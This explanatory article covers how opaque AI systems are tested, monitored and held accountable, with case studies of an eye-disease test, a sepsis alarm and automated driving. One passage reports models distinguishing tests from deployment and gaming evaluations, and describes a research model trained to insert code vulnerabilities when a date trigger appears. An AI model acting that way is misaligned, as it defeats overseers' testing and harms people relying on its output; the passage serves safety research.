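# Operating AI systems safely without understanding their inner workings

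## What an operator can know about an opaque AI system

Most AI systems in use today run on neural networks, which are large sets of numbers that a training procedure adjusts, example by example, until the outputs are right often enough. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the rules that the finished network applies, and usually nobody can work out those rules from the numbers. A system is opaque when people use it without knowing the computations that produce its outputs. Hospitals, carmakers, insurers and software companies all run such systems. The operator, whoever is running the system at the time, has to rely on other evidence, mainly records of what the system has done so far.

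### Behaviour and mechanism

Medicine has long used drugs before anyone could explain how they work. A regulator may approve a drug because trials show that it helps a certain group of patients at a certain dose. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls this gap in understanding "intellectual debt", and *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, applies the term to AI. The gap is tolerable for a single drug or a single system, whose effects people can isolate. It grows as systems multiply and interact, because nobody can test enough combinations to find all the bad ones.

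A doctor who prescribes such a drug has behavioural knowledge of what tends to happen when a given kind of patient takes it. Mechanistic understanding would mean knowing how the drug produces those effects. Behavioural study of a neural network means comparing its inputs with its outputs over a finite set of tests, while mechanistic study means examining its parameters and the intermediate values it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these internals, concludes that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. The methods also tend to fail on inputs unlike those used to develop them, and they are hard to apply to the largest models.

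### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an insurer buys an AI model to sort incoming claims into urgent and routine. The firm that built the model is the developer, the insurer that uses it under its own authority is the deployer, and the clerk who acts on the sorting is the user. Before launch, experienced staff check how the model sorted all 300 claims in a test and find no mistakes. What error rate can the insurer rule out?

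Let p be the chance that the model missorts a claim. If the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A clean run cannot prove that p is zero. It can only exclude values of p so high that a clean run would have been a fluke. If "fluke" means a chance below 5%, the limit lies where

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

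The same calculation for n clean trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

At 10,000 claims a month, the 1% bound allows about 100 missorted claims a month. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the insurer can't promise that based on the trial. A single error among the 300 trial claims would have raised the bound to about 1.6%. To lower the bound to one expected error a month, the insurer would need about 30,000 trial claims without an error, which is three months of its real workload.

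When a failure could kill people, testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system is safe enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of airliners, whose critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aviation engineers therefore also examine the design until they have good reason to think that it contains few faults or none, which makes each hour of testing stronger evidence. With no other information, n hours without failure give about even odds of another n. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same n hours support an expectation of another 10n. In this example, understanding the design lets engineers extrapolate ten times as far from the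 same tests, an advantage that the operator of an opaque system lacks.

The bound also holds only if the trials are random draws from the real pattern of use, as Bloomfield and Rushby stress, and whoever marks the results does so correctly. Suppose the insurer took all 300 claims from household policies, while a tenth of its real claims concern travel. The model could missort every travel claim, 1,000 a month, without changing the test result, and testing more household claims would not reveal the errors.

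An operator first needs a specified purpose for the system, because it determines which uses to sample in trials and what counts as failure. The purpose has to name the task, the users, the people the system affects and the conditions of use. Makers of automated cars call these conditions the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather they designed the system for.

The way a system is used can move away from its stated purpose. According to MITRE, the usual causes are that data, surroundings and people's habits change, so performance drifts, and that people use the system in ways its makers did not foresee. An operator therefore needs tests, logs, alarms, limits on what the system may do, and ways to stop it and undo its effects, so that these changes can be detected and dealt with. For the insurer, these measures can be simple. If staff re-sort a random 75 claims by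 hand each week and find no errors, they renew the 1% bound every four weeks. A count of claims by type would have revealed the missing travel claims.

Even then the bound never reaches zero, and the remaining failures harm people. MITRE recounts that around 2014 the British authorities used voice recognition to catch cheating in an English test for foreign applicants. The government did not understand how often the software erred, and undertrained staff checked the recordings it flagged. Britain cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error, harming applicants who had followed every rule. Someone has to answer for such harm, and it is better to decide who before the system is put into use.

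### The case for looking inside

Some researchers think that no amount of behavioural evidence is enough for the most capable models, because the models may behave differently under test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could then miss dangerous capabilities before release. The trials in the insurer's arithmetic would no longer be a sample of real use, however carefully anyone had chosen them.

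Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. No number of tests dated 2023 would have revealed the hidden behaviour, and standard safety training did not remove it. In follow-up work, researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of such models, and it predicted almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered.

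Barez and colleagues conclude from such cases that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that they guarantee nothing beyond the inputs tested. They argue that mechanistic analysis is necessary to show that a capability is absent or to give guarantees about untested inputs. They acknowledge that this analysis can create false confidence. If a search for a "deception circuit" covers 30% of a model's computations and finds nothing, the circuit may be in the other 70%. They also acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on whether better training will one day make such analysis unnecessary.

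How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Nobody is likely to have planted a trigger in a model that sorts household claims, and a random sample of its real work catches most of what can go wrong. This matters more for a general-purpose model that writes code on live systems, because its uses vary widely and a rare failure may be the most harmful one. Philosophers of medicine debate the related question of whether a doctor may act on a recommendation that nobody can explain.

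### Who answers for a failure

Suppose the model puts an injured policyholder's claim in the routine pile, and she waits three weeks for money she needed at once. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, distinguish several senses in which someone or something could be responsible. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever contributed to the outcome, which here could include the model, the developer's choice of training data, and the clerk who did not reread the claim. An AI system can be responsible only in this sense. Moral responsibility, on their account, is answerability. A person is morally responsible if others can fairly ask her to justify what she did, and a good answer may clear her of blame. Legal responsibility falls on whoever the law compels to pay compensation, obey an order or bear a punishment. These responsibilities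 often fall on different parties. The clerk helped to cause the delay, but she may have a good justification, and her employer may still have to pay.

Civil law mostly assigns the cost of harm through negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the injured person must show that someone caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. A deployer that assessed the risks diligently and followed good practice has a defence, though Ryan and colleagues point out that engineers have not yet agreed on what good practice is for machine learning. Under strict liability, the injured person must show that the product had a defect that caused the harm, and the maker has to pay even if it took every precaution.

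In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this practice. People are held responsible for what they can foresee and control. The developer of a learning system decides how it learns but cannot foresee what it will do with a new input, and the deployer can foresee even less. The machine cannot be held responsible either. This would leave a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms. Not everyone objects to such a gap, and Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, whom Ryan and colleagues cite, note that it at least spares people unfair blame.

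Ryan and colleagues do not stop there, and their idea of answerability suggests a reply. A party can answer for its decision to rely on the system without having foreseen the particular output. The developer knew at release that some outputs would be unpredictable, and the insurer knew that its 300 trials did not rule out 100 errors a month. Others can ask each of them why that was acceptable and what they did about the remaining risk. This reply seems right, but it does not identify a culprit for every bad output, and in some cases there may be none. Strict liability can make a party pay compensation even when no culprit is found.

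The opposite mistake, at least as common in practice, is to blame the person nearest to the output for something she did not make and could not properly check. Ryan and colleagues call this a liability sink. So many people contribute to an AI system, from data suppliers to regulators, that it is also difficult, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the outcome. Ryan and colleagues propose writing down beforehand who has which duty, and presenting this as part of the evidence that the system is fit for use.

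### A safe AI and an AI used safely

Engineers can design around the limits of testing. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that research puts too much effort into proving that AI itself is safe. Such proof requires either knowledge of the AI's internals or tight constraints that remove much of what made it worth using. They propose designing the wider system so that its safety does not depend on the AI.

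Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a modern car with cameras and AI image analysis. The AI can make cruise control smoother and warn of cars in the blind spot. They argue that neither function is critical so long as something else prevents collisions. Radar or laser ranging with simple rules can do that, and sensors on the car can keep it in its lane by following a cable in the road bed. Laying a cable under every road would be a large undertaking, however, and they grant that AI is sometimes the only realistic option in autonomous driving. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that a safeguard that has to recognise other vehicles often needs AI to do so, and then needs a safeguard of its own.

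A monitor that can switch control from an AI to older software works best where the plant already has an independent safety function, such as the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In every control cycle, the monitor checks the state of the plant and selects which of the two may act. If the AI behaves oddly, the result is a switch back to the older software or, at worst, a needless shutdown, which reduces reliability but not safety. Without an independent safety function, the monitor must detect trouble before the plant becomes unsafe and while the older software can still recover. A fast process may not leave enough time for the switch.

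Winther and Fredriksen cover only physical systems and leave out the people who work with the AI. The insurer could still borrow from their approach, for instance with a fixed rule that every claim mentioning an injury goes to a human, whatever label the model gives it. But office work rarely offers a measurement, like a pressure reading, that shows in time that something is going wrong, such as a claim being wrongly delayed, so the safeguard is weaker there.

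The older field of system safety centres on people. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the lessons of the engineer Nancy Leveson, beginning with her claim that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions. Reliability is not necessary because an erratic AI with good safeguards can be part of a safe system. Dobbe shows that it is not sufficient with the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. Even if engineers remove the measurable bias from its outputs, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next version, a fault that testing the software alone would not reveal.

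In Dobbe's account, the person or machine in control also needs a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and a working model of the process under control. A human controller needs a model of how the AI behaves as well. Dobbe does not require complete knowledge of the AI's internal computations. Dobbe finds that none of the four conditions was adequately met in the Netherlands' automated search for welfare fraud, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families in the childcare benefits scandal. The risk classification used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguard against false accusations, and ignored their effects on families.

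One of Leveson's lessons, that blame is the enemy of safety, is in tension with the demand that someone answer for harm. Staff who fear punishment stop reporting near misses, and the operator loses some of its best safety information. The conflict is real for negligence, which requires showing that somebody fell short. It is milder for strict liability, under which a company can compensate the injured person while its staff report freely on what went wrong.

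## Clinical AI: an eye-disease test and a sepsis alarm

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician reading the images. The same year, Epic Systems, a large maker of medical-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. IDx-DR had one narrow task and a trial designed to test it on that task. Epic's model spread to hundreds of hospitals, but researchers did not publish what they described as its first independent validation until about three years after its release.

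### A test with a narrow label

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, and treatment works best early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx, a company in Iowa, built a test that a primary care clinic could run itself. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One program checks whether the images are good enough, and a second reports within seconds whether it has detected disease.

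The FDA's decision summary states the intended use in two sentences, and almost every phrase in them excludes something. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces the summary in its device database as *IDx-DR*.

| Words of the intended use | What they settle |
|---|---|
| "for use by health care providers" | Patients do not run the test themselves, and only a physician can order it. |
| "to automatically detect" | The software gives the result, and no clinician has to read the images. |
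| "more than mild diabetic retinopathy" | The answer is yes or no at one level of severity. The test does not cover glaucoma or any other disease. |
| "in adults diagnosed with diabetes" | Clinics may not use it on children or to find out who has diabetes. |
| "who have not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy" | The test finds new cases and does not follow known ones. |
| "for use with the Topcon NW400" | Images from any other camera are outside the label. |

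The label also includes instructions for each result. Patients who test positive should see an eye specialist at once, and those who test negative should be tested again later. If the software gives no result even after eye drops have widened the pupils, the patient should also see a specialist, because disease may have spoiled the images.

IDx tested the whole procedure where it would be used, in ten primary care practices, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy between January and July 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients with a different camera, along with scans of the central retina. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded those photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. IDx paid for the trial,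 but an outside firm locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

The analysis covered the 819 people for whom both methods gave a result. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of about 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of about 91% after correcting for how the trial recruited patients. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

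Both results beat their targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, novice photographers and less selected patients. Real clinics also have novice photographers and less selected patients, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

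IDx also accepted liability for the system's results when clinics use it as labelled. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this liability as contractual and the arrangement as exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image cannot check the result. The narrow label also makes it easier for IDx to accept liability, because IDx has measured error rates for these patients and this camera. A company can withdraw such a promise, but from December 2026 EU law will hold makers of defective medical software liable regardless of what they have promised.

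*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* records that IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore and that its maker is Digital Diagnostics. The company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. The FDA cleared a new version in June 2022, which was only slightly more accurate than the old one. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists a sensitivity of 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the old version, and a specificity of 90.1%, compared with 89.5%. The new version gave a usable result for slightly fewer patients. Supporting a cheaper handheld camera took much more work. The camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view, so the company paired it with a separate system, LumineticsGo, and ran a new study at eight clinics in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

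### What a positive result is worth

A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely it is that she has the disease. Sensitivity and specificity do not answer that question until someone adds the prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease. The chance that a positive result is correct is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

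In the trial, about 24% of the patients had more than mild disease. Suppose another clinic tests people whose diabetes is recent and well controlled, and only 5% of them have more than mild disease. If the test has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% in both places, 10,000 tests would give the following results.

| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 24% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 2,400 | 500 |
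| Have it and test positive | 2,088 | 435 |
| Have it and test negative | 312 | 65 |
| Do not have it but test positive | 684 | 855 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 75% | 34% |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 4.3% | 0.7% |

The software is the same in both columns, but in the second clinic two out of three referrals are unnecessary. Negative results are more trustworthy there, though. A clinic that reads only the trial's headline figures would miss both effects.

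Even the trial's own disease rate of 24% partly reflects its design. Midway through, recruiters began looking for people with poorly controlled blood sugar, because the trial needed enough diseased patients to measure sensitivity. Of the 500 analysed patients recruited without this targeting, 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, about 70% of positive results would be correct. Sensitivity may also vary with the population. IDx-DR caught every patient above a certain grade of severity and missed 25 with milder disease, so a clinic with mostly mild cases could expect it to miss a larger share.

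The FDA judged these errors tolerable because a false positive leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway, and a false negative delays treatment of a slowly progressing disease that the next test has another chance to detect. Sepsis allows much less delay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour that treatment is late.

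### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The first Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies facts about the patient by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. Epic developed the formula on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the score at which staff would get an alert.

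In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The researchers measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's documents and related reports had given 0.76 to 0.83.

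At the alert threshold that Michigan used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. An alarm is most useful for patients whom the staff have overlooked. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 alerts.

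Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's objection that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that a hospital should do first. Epic argued that their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that a higher one would spare doctors and nurses many false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients in time. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic also denied the model was secret, saying its customers could see the full formula and the inputs.

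A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already misses. The threshold also does not affect the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The definition of sepsis better explains the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

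Later work suggested that part of the model's apparent skill came from doctors' own suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) summarises a 2024 study in which the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

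Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. It released the new version in 2022. The new model combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum. Hospitals can train it on their own records, and Epic replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition.

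*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new model did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

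The results varied widely between hospitals. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, this left 30% of sepsis patients without a usable score before they met the criteria for sepsis. A hospital can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours to relieve its staff, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

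Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, was more careful. It trained the new model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters, then ran it from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The hospital group could consider these results before alerts interrupted nurses or doctors came to rely on them.

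### Keeping watch after release

When a medical AI system is updated, its earlier trial may no longer apply. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it required a protocol that defined how large a software change would need a new submission. Makers can now also have future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new submission for each.

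An eye-test company might plan to retrain its software every year and release the new version only if its sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of images stayed above set levels. A version that also detected glaucoma would have a new intended use and need a new submission. The FDA issued its first final guidance on such plans in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August 2025 version, which includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires a submission.

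These plans cover only the changes a maker chooses to make, but performance can also drift while the software stays the same. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* offers two possible reasons. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for an overstretched staff. It is impossible to tell which from the number of alerts alone.

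To tell whether accuracy has fallen, an operator needs confirmed diagnoses. Suppose that IDx-DR's sensitivity drops from 87% to 75% at some clinic, perhaps because its camera has aged. The clinic wants a check that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and that notices a drop of this size 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of diseased patients it must examine is

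n = [(1.645 × √(0.87 × 0.13) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.87 − 0.75)]² ≈ 58.5, or 59 patients.

The factors 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. (The 3/n bound for a clean record is no help here, because a test that misses 13% of cases when it works properly will not have a clean record for long.)

At a prevalence of 5%, the clinic has to establish the true diagnosis of about 1,180 patients to find 59 with the disease. At 20 tests a week, that would take more than a year. The clinic cannot follow up only the positive results, because every missed case is among the patients who tested negative, and the procedure does not send them to a specialist. Detecting a smaller drop, from 87% to 82%, would take 308 patients with the disease, or more than 6,000 tests with verified diagnoses.

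Sixty such clinics could collect 1,180 verified results in a week if they pooled their data, so monitoring is more realistic for the maker or a large network than for a single practice. Someone would still have to pay for eye exams for people who tested negative. A sepsis alarm is cheaper to monitor because a hospital can compute the diagnosis from records it already keeps. Mass General Brigham measured its model's performance every week of the silent trial and found no drift.

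The FDA does not generally require such monitoring. Its draft guidance of January 2025 encouraged makers to plan for it, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Generative AI is harder to fit to a fixed intended use because it can produce free text in answer to almost any question. The FDA's outside advisers discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when the topic was mental-health devices.

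US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so IDx-DR needed the FDA's authorisation. In its 2022 guidance, the agency gave sepsis alarms as an example of software it regulates, reasoning that a clinician in an emergency has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. In January 2026 it revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

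### Whether accuracy is enough

Under the exemption, a clinician's ability to review the reasoning replaces the regulator's review of the product. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned the value of such reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He cites aspirin, which worked before anyone could explain how. Theories of how a disease works are often incomplete or wrong, and treatments that looked sound in theory have failed in trials. London concludes that careful testing is a better reason to trust a system than an explanation of its output, and that patients may suffer if hospitals give up accuracy to get explanations. He limits this conclusion to the task and patients the system was tested on. He also warns that a model can predict well without showing what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment.

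Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, took the opposite side the same year in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An interpretable model, in her sense, is one whose steps a person can follow, such as a short points score. She argues that these models are often as accurate as complex ones on structured data, such as laboratory values and patient histories. She distrusts explanations that a second program produces after the fact, because an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, so any other must differ from it somewhere. Interpretable models also let people spot mistakes. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She proposes that nobody should use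 an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

IDx-DR supports London's view. The family doctor who acts on the result has no explanation of it, and the case for relying on it comes from a trial in the right setting with the right patients. But the system's design is partly understandable. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, detect the small bulges, bleeds and fatty deposits that eye doctors have long used to recognise the disease, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this makes the system more robust and less likely to perform worse for some ethnic groups, because the signs are the same in everyone. The trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but it did find more false positives in patients under 65. Explaining such a pattern takes some knowledge of what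 the software is designed to detect. In this case, the design suggests that the software may be mistaking a shiny membrane, common in younger retinas, for fatty deposits.

The sepsis model complicates both London's and Rudin's positions. Its first version was a weighted sum, a type of model usually called interpretable, and customers could read the formula. It still performed badly at several hospitals, including the two county emergency departments that Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The readable formula was therefore no substitute for the testing London favors. But it could have helped in the way Rudin describes, because anyone who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs had reason to ask whether the model was merely reflecting suspicions doctors already had.

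The second version is more accurate than the first and harder to interpret, but Epic changed the definition of sepsis at the same time and let hospitals train the model on their own patients. Either change could account for some of the improvement, so it is not clear evidence against Rudin's claim. A fair test would train a simple weighted sum on the same data, with the same definition of sepsis, and compare the two models. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to do this.

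London's position also depends on having a trustworthy standard to test against. Eye disease has one, because expert readers can grade higher-quality photographs without knowing what the software found. Sepsis has several competing definitions. When Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three of them, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85. An alarm in use can also influence the standard. Two of those definitions require a doctor to have ordered antibiotics or laboratory cultures, which an alert may prompt. A false alarm can then be recorded as a correct one, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, but were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched models.

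## Automated driving: defined operating conditions and the human who takes over

A family doctor has days to arrange a referral after a positive eye test, but a person in the driver's seat of an automated car may have a few seconds to correct the software. Whether she has to watch for its mistakes depends on the conditions in which the carmaker designed the system to work and the part of the driving that the design leaves to her.

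### Who is driving

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions the carmaker designed it for, such as dry motorways in daylight. The domain plays the same role as the intended use on a medical device's label, except that a car can leave its domain mid-journey.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a person could. Disputes about responsibility mostly concern the three levels in this table.

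| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, at all times | The driver, often without any warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system, within its domain | The driver, after a request to take over |
| 4, high automation | The system, within its domain | The system, which brings the car to a safe state |

The levels describe how the human and the system divide the driving, not how well the system drives. A Level 2 system may steer faultlessly for hours, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. At Level 3, that person may look away from the road but must remain able to drive.

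### Leaving the domain

UN Regulation No 157, the first international rule for approving Level 3 cars, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which later amendments raised to 130 km/h. The regulation also specifies what the car must do when it reaches the limits of its defined operating conditions.

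The car first has to detect that it is about to leave its defined operating conditions. A map can show the end of a motorway in advance, but heavy rain may stop a sensor from working without warning. The car must also keep checking that the driver is in her seat, belted and awake, because a sleeping driver can't respond to a takeover request.

Next the car signals the driver to take over, and makes the signal more insistent within four seconds if she does not respond. It keeps driving for at least ten seconds to give her time. If she still has not responded, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If a collision is imminent, the car has to act at once.

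These figures determine how far ahead a car must recognise an exit that it can foresee. At a speed of v metres per second, ten seconds of waiting followed by a stop at that rate take

10v + v²/(2 × 4) metres.

At 60 km/h this is about 200 metres, and at 130 km/h about 525. If the car leaves its domain suddenly, without this much warning, it may have to drive outside the domain for ten seconds. Designers therefore need to set the domain's limits well inside what the system can handle.

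Ten seconds may also be too short for the driver to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A design that depends on a prompt takeover would fail for the slowest of them, which is why the regulation requires the car to be able to stop on its own.

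Finally, the car has to record what happened. A conventional event data recorder stores a few seconds of speed, braking and steering around a crash, which may not show whether a person or the software was driving. Regulation 157 therefore requires a second log of the times when the system was switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre or a stop.

### The Tempe crash

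None of these protections worked in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber was testing a prototype automated driving system on public roads in a modified Volvo, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to step in when it failed. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

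| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that she is in the car's path, and a one-second suppression of braking begins. |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown. |
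| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel. |

At first the system had enough time to stop. But each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system recognised the danger too late to stop. At about 44 mph, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 28 metres, a distance the car covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed.

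Uber had introduced the one-second delay because the prototype often detected hazards that did not exist, and braking suddenly for them is dangerous. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to act, but the system did not alert her until the second was over. If the system then calculated that hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, it only slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its prototype was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system working, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

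The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at a work phone. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's impairment by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one some months earlier. A camera recorded the driver, but managers seldom checked the footage.

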